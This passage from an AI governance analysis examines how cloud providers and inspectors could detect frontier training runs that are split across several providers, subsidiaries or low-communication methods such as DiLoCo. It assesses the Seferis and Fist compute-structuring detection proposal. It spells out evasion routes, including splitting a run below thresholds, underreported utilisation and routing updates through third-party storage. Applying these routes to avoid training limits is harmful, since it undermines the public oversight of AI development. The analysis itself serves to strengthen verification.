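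Employees who are Chinese citizens could also face pressure from their own government. In May 2025, when the United States warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. It could presumably say the same about an employee who helped BIS enforce the rental rule, and whose family might still live in China.

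Language may also affect which employees understand a customer's project. A provider that serves Chinese developers has reason to employ Mandarin speakers in sales and support, and they would read the customer's messages and understand its job names. A technician who speaks Malay or English but not Mandarin might maintain the same racks for a year and learn little about the project. The employees best able to explain it would then be those with the closest ties to the customer, as was apparently the case with the Unit 8200 veterans on Microsoft's staff in Israel.

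An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would not bind Indonesia. The engineer in Jakarta might have seen a Chinese developer's undeclared run, but she is Indonesian and works in Indonesia for an Indonesian company. Washington and Beijing could promise to let their own providers' staff attend the supervised interviews that Baker and colleagues propose, but they would have to ask Indonesia to let Indosat's staff attend.

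## Training runs divided among several providers

The largest developers rent from more than one provider, so inspectors who wanted to question the staff behind one training run might have to visit several companies as well as several countries. In 2024 Heim and colleagues named Microsoft as OpenAI's cloud partner, and Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as Anthropic's. OpenAI has since added CoreWeave, and Anthropic now has three main cloud suppliers.

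Developers probably divide training runs among providers mainly to get enough capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid takes over 55 months to process, and that power companies are reluctant to sign very large contracts for one site. A developer that needs more chips this year has to rent them wherever a provider already has the power. Renting from several companies also lets it compare prices and makes it less dependent on any one of them.

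People in the industry know that Anthropic also uses other companies' machines, so a network engineer at Amazon who sees only part of its work has no reason to find that suspicious.

A single run can also use several sites that belong to one company. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI calculated that a very large run could use 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. If one provider owns all the sites, its engineers maintain the links and can see the whole job, and the US export rule of November 2026 already counts linked data centres together. If the sites belong to different providers, normally no employee of any provider sees the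 whole job.

### A quarter of a run

Suppose an agreement forbids unlicensed runs above 10^26 operations, and a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four providers. Each part is 3 × 10^25 operations, or about 11,500 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, each provider earns about $50 million. Each provider's staff see a large customer, but no run above the limit. Heim and Egan's suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the limit would not go off, because each provider supplies 30% of the limit.

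The rest of what the staff see depends on whether the parts run at the same time or one after another. If they run at the same time, each cluster regularly exchanges updates with the other three. If they run one after another, each cluster after the first starts from a partly trained model, and each except the last sends the model it produces elsewhere. A partly trained model with a trillion weights takes up about 15 terabytes and would take more than three hours to move at 10 gigabits a second, so an engineer could notice the transfer. But a customer that uses several clouds also has ordinary reasons to copy models and datasets between them.

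### Adding up related jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find runs like this. "Compute structuring" is their term for splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation. It comes from finance, where structuring means breaking a large payment into smaller ones that a bank doesn't have to report. Fist also worked on the paper by Heim and colleagues, and the method relies on the provider records described there. It makes five assumptions:

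1. Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to train a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can establish who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central authority, with code numbers in place of names if necessary.
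5. Developers want to finish training a model within about 18 months.

Each provider first sorts its jobs. If a customer declares a job to be training, the provider classifies it as training. It checks every other job against set thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, while one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training and may need a closer look.

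The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, because smaller jobs may be parts of one training run. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24, which about 380 H100s would reach in 90 days.

A second program examines all of a customer's suspected training jobs. It adds up jobs that followed one another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. It marks the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed could train a frontier model within three to four years. In the example, the authority would receive four reports of 3 × 10^25 operations each under the same customer code, and their sum would be above the limit.

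Seferis and Fist did not try the method on real or simulated jobs, and they give no figures for the speed, bandwidth or data-exchange thresholds. Their main argument about disguised jobs is that a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing, speed and bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for the total number of operations, which stays the same however the customer divides the work, but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it between sites.

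### Testing the thresholds

A three-year run of 10^26 operations needs about 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. If the authority set the speed threshold at that level, each of the four providers in the example would flag the developer without pooling records, because its 11,500 H100s are nearly four times as fast.

The same threshold would flag every customer running a single job on more than 3,100 H100s, including a company that only answers chatbot requests. Its service could count as potential training because of its speed alone, and the second program would then mark it for inspection. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for around 5,000 clusters of this size.

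Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, and they expect false alarms to be a small burden because so few companies can afford frontier training. But the largest developers would constantly trigger both this alarm and Heim and Egan's warnings.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and make pooling essential. A threshold based on Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, would be roughly 15,700 H100s. The developer in the example would be below that at every provider, so the authority could detect it only from the combined figures.

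The fifth assumption fits what developers do now. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Seferis and Fist consider a developer that needs three years or more for a run "effectively safe", because its rivals will have overtaken it by then. This assumes that the rivals keep making progress. If an agreement had stopped them, a slow, secret run could still produce the world's most capable model.

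### Who would have to report

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter now looks doubtful. Heim and colleagues listed nine leading hyperscalers in 2024, though Meta, for one, mainly supplied itself. Adding CoreWeave would bring the count to ten, and Aolani Cloud would be the eleventh if it built its planned cluster for ByteDance.

The assumption is also about providers that could host an entire frontier run, but a divided run needs only providers that can host a share of it. In the example, a share is 11,500 H100s, and probably well over ten companies have that many.

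Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers is not important. The number doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is harder to include every provider in a large pool, and one missing provider can change the result. If only three of the four providers report, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the limit.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the system for pooling reports only partly exists. They think the technical side is easy and the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and an international body. They say providers could start exchanging information voluntarily. Competition authorities might object to rival companies telling one another how much their customers buy, so it would probably be safer to send the information to a central authority. American providers would also need their customers' consent or a legal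 order before sending such records to the US government.

Seferis and Fist are more confident about customer identity, since providers already collect names, addresses and payment details. But those details can point to the wrong company, as they did when a Chinese developer rented servers through a Malaysian company with local directors. If a different subsidiary signs each of the four contracts, the authority receives four customer codes and has no reason to add the figures together. To prevent this, the codes would have to identify the ultimate parent company. The new US export rule gives providers a reason to find out which company that is for some foreign customers.

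The providers would also have to count operations in the same way. If they all assumed 28% utilisation when the real figure was 34%, their reports would add up to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. Assuming the chips' theoretical maximum would avoid such underestimates, but the same run would then appear as 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and many customers with much smaller runs would also appear to exceed the limit.

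Even an accurate total doesn't prove a violation, because four separate models of 3 × 10^25 operations each would produce the same sum.

### Training with little traffic between sites

In ordinary data parallelism, the four clusters would have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, two bytes per gradient and five-second steps, each site would send about 3 terabytes per step, or 4,800 gigabits a second. The providers would probably have to install private fibre links for this, so their network planners would know that the clusters were working together.

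Newer methods make such links unnecessary. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps. Each then calculates how far its weights have moved from the common starting point, and all the sites apply the average movement. In its simplest form, the update is

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

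When α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. Sites that do this every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much data as sites that combine their gradients after every step. They can send even less by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 3,000 times less communication than ordinary data parallelism, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models with more than 100 billion weights.

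*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies, which use this research to connect distant clusters, and communities, which use it to train models over the internet without central control. A developer with contracts at four cloud providers falls between the two, because it has large clusters but no single company runs the network between them.

In the most relevant test of joined-up clusters, Google researchers trained one model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because a company planning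 a large run would reserve more bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts the links at 2 to 5 gigabits a second and says existing internet connections between data centres can more or less provide that.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet-based run in the table below. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part. Participants trained separately for about 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates.

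| Test | Size of model | Sites | Traffic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, distant sites | 12 billion weights | Eight groups of chips in four US regions | Low enough for links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Not compared |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, quality tests | Up to 9 billion weights | Eight groups of chips | 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198, in a simulation with 5 billion weights | At 9 billion weights, 68.0% on text tests against 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests against 56.2% |
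| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion weights | Up to 20 participants at a time | Updates over 146 times smaller, sent every 30 steps | 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B; 80.6% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, against 84.3% |

Google's results suggest that the loss of quality is small, though at 5 billion weights the model scored two percentage points lower on images. But Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the loss follows the same curve, splitting the run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations across four sites would make it about as good as an ordinary run of 9 × 10^25, though it would still exceed a limit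 on the number of operations.

The Covenant-72B comparison is weaker evidence, because Llama 2 was trained on different data and nearly twice as many tokens. The run shows that the method works with 72 billion weights, but not how much it lowers the model's quality.

All these runs were far below frontier scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.5% of the 10^26 limit, though it would have needed approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The cloud companies involved might not have noticed anything, since a customer with eight B200s is not unusual. Volunteers can also train a model without large machines. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, describes training a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer chips. Each machine held only one stage of the model, so none had all the weights.

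Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade. The largest training runs over the internet so far used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest frontier models. A developer with four big cloud contracts wouldn't face this obstacle, because it already has the chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a related worry, that governments will lose track of who owns which chips. If a run were divided among commercial clouds, the chips would be as easy to find as before, but it would be harder to tell which ones were working together.

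### Would the traffic stand out?

Seferis and Fist give three reasons why a provider would still notice a run divided in this way. Even a thousandth of the usual traffic is a lot for a frontier model, the exchanges happen at regular intervals, and nobody has shown that the methods work at the largest scale. Their examples had at most a billion weights, and tests have since become much bigger, but the third reason still holds in 2026.

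The calculation below applies the newer methods to the example of four sites, again with a trillion weights and five-second steps. None of the research groups has tested a model of this size. Google's method sends a twenty-fourth of the weights at every step, and the calculation uses four bits per number. Covenant-72B's participants sent one in 64 of the changes, using 14 bits for each change and its position.

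| Method | Data sent by each site | Average rate | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3 terabytes every 5 seconds | 4,800 gigabits a second | 4.7 million terabytes |
| Google's | 21 gigabytes every 5 seconds | 33 gigabits a second | 32,000 terabytes |
| Covenant-72B's | 27 gigabytes every 150 seconds | 1.5 gigabits a second | 1,400 terabytes |

Each site's share of the training text would be only about 20 terabytes. On a cluster used only for training, even 1,400 terabytes of outgoing data would be conspicuous, as Seferis and Fist expect. But a customer that saved a 15-terabyte copy of its model to another cloud every day would send almost as much, and an engineer would not find that unusual.

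The choice of threshold is therefore difficult. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the product of the model's size and the number of updates. In the example, that product is about 3.1 million terabytes. A threshold a thousand times lower would catch Google's method but not Covenant-72B's. One ten thousand times lower would catch both, but also the customer who makes daily backups.

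Regular timing is also becoming a weaker clue. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided the model into pieces of nearly equal size and sent one at every step to avoid sudden peaks in traffic. The traffic then looks more like a steady stream than a burst every few minutes.

A provider may not be able to see where the data end up, either. Each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded its updates to storage at the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there. This made contributions easier to check, but it also meant that the clusters never had to connect to each other directly. Pooled records would have to include those of large storage companies to show the connection between the clusters.

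Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if the parts of a run need almost no communication with each other. A developer might train several specialised parts of a model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have tried this only with small models. Seferis and Fist suggest that governments should follow this research closely, and that checks built into the hardware may become necessary.

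Reinforcement learning is a more common reason for sites to exchange little data. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model on more than 800 machines in different places, and the machines that generated attempts at tasks used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. If a developer divided such a run among four clouds, the staff of three might see only inference. The method's tendency to flag large inference clusters would help here by keeping those three providers' jobs in the calculation.

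### What four engineers could confirm

Suppose the developer tells the authorities that it trained four separate models, one at each provider, with 3 × 10^25 operations each. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, an engineer from each provider reads the part of the declaration about her own company, which lists 11,500 chips used for 90 days of training. All four engineers truthfully confirm their parts.

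In ordinary training, a failed chip in one cluster would hold up the other three. The four engineers would remember stoppages at the same times, which might reveal that their clusters were part of the same run. Google designed its newer method to prevent these shared stoppages. In its simulations, the other groups of chips kept working when one group failed, and the failed group caught up later.

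The inspectors would learn more by asking each engineer how much data left her cluster, how often, and to which addresses. They would then have to compare the four answers themselves, because no engineer could know that the other clusters had sent similar amounts of data over the same three months.
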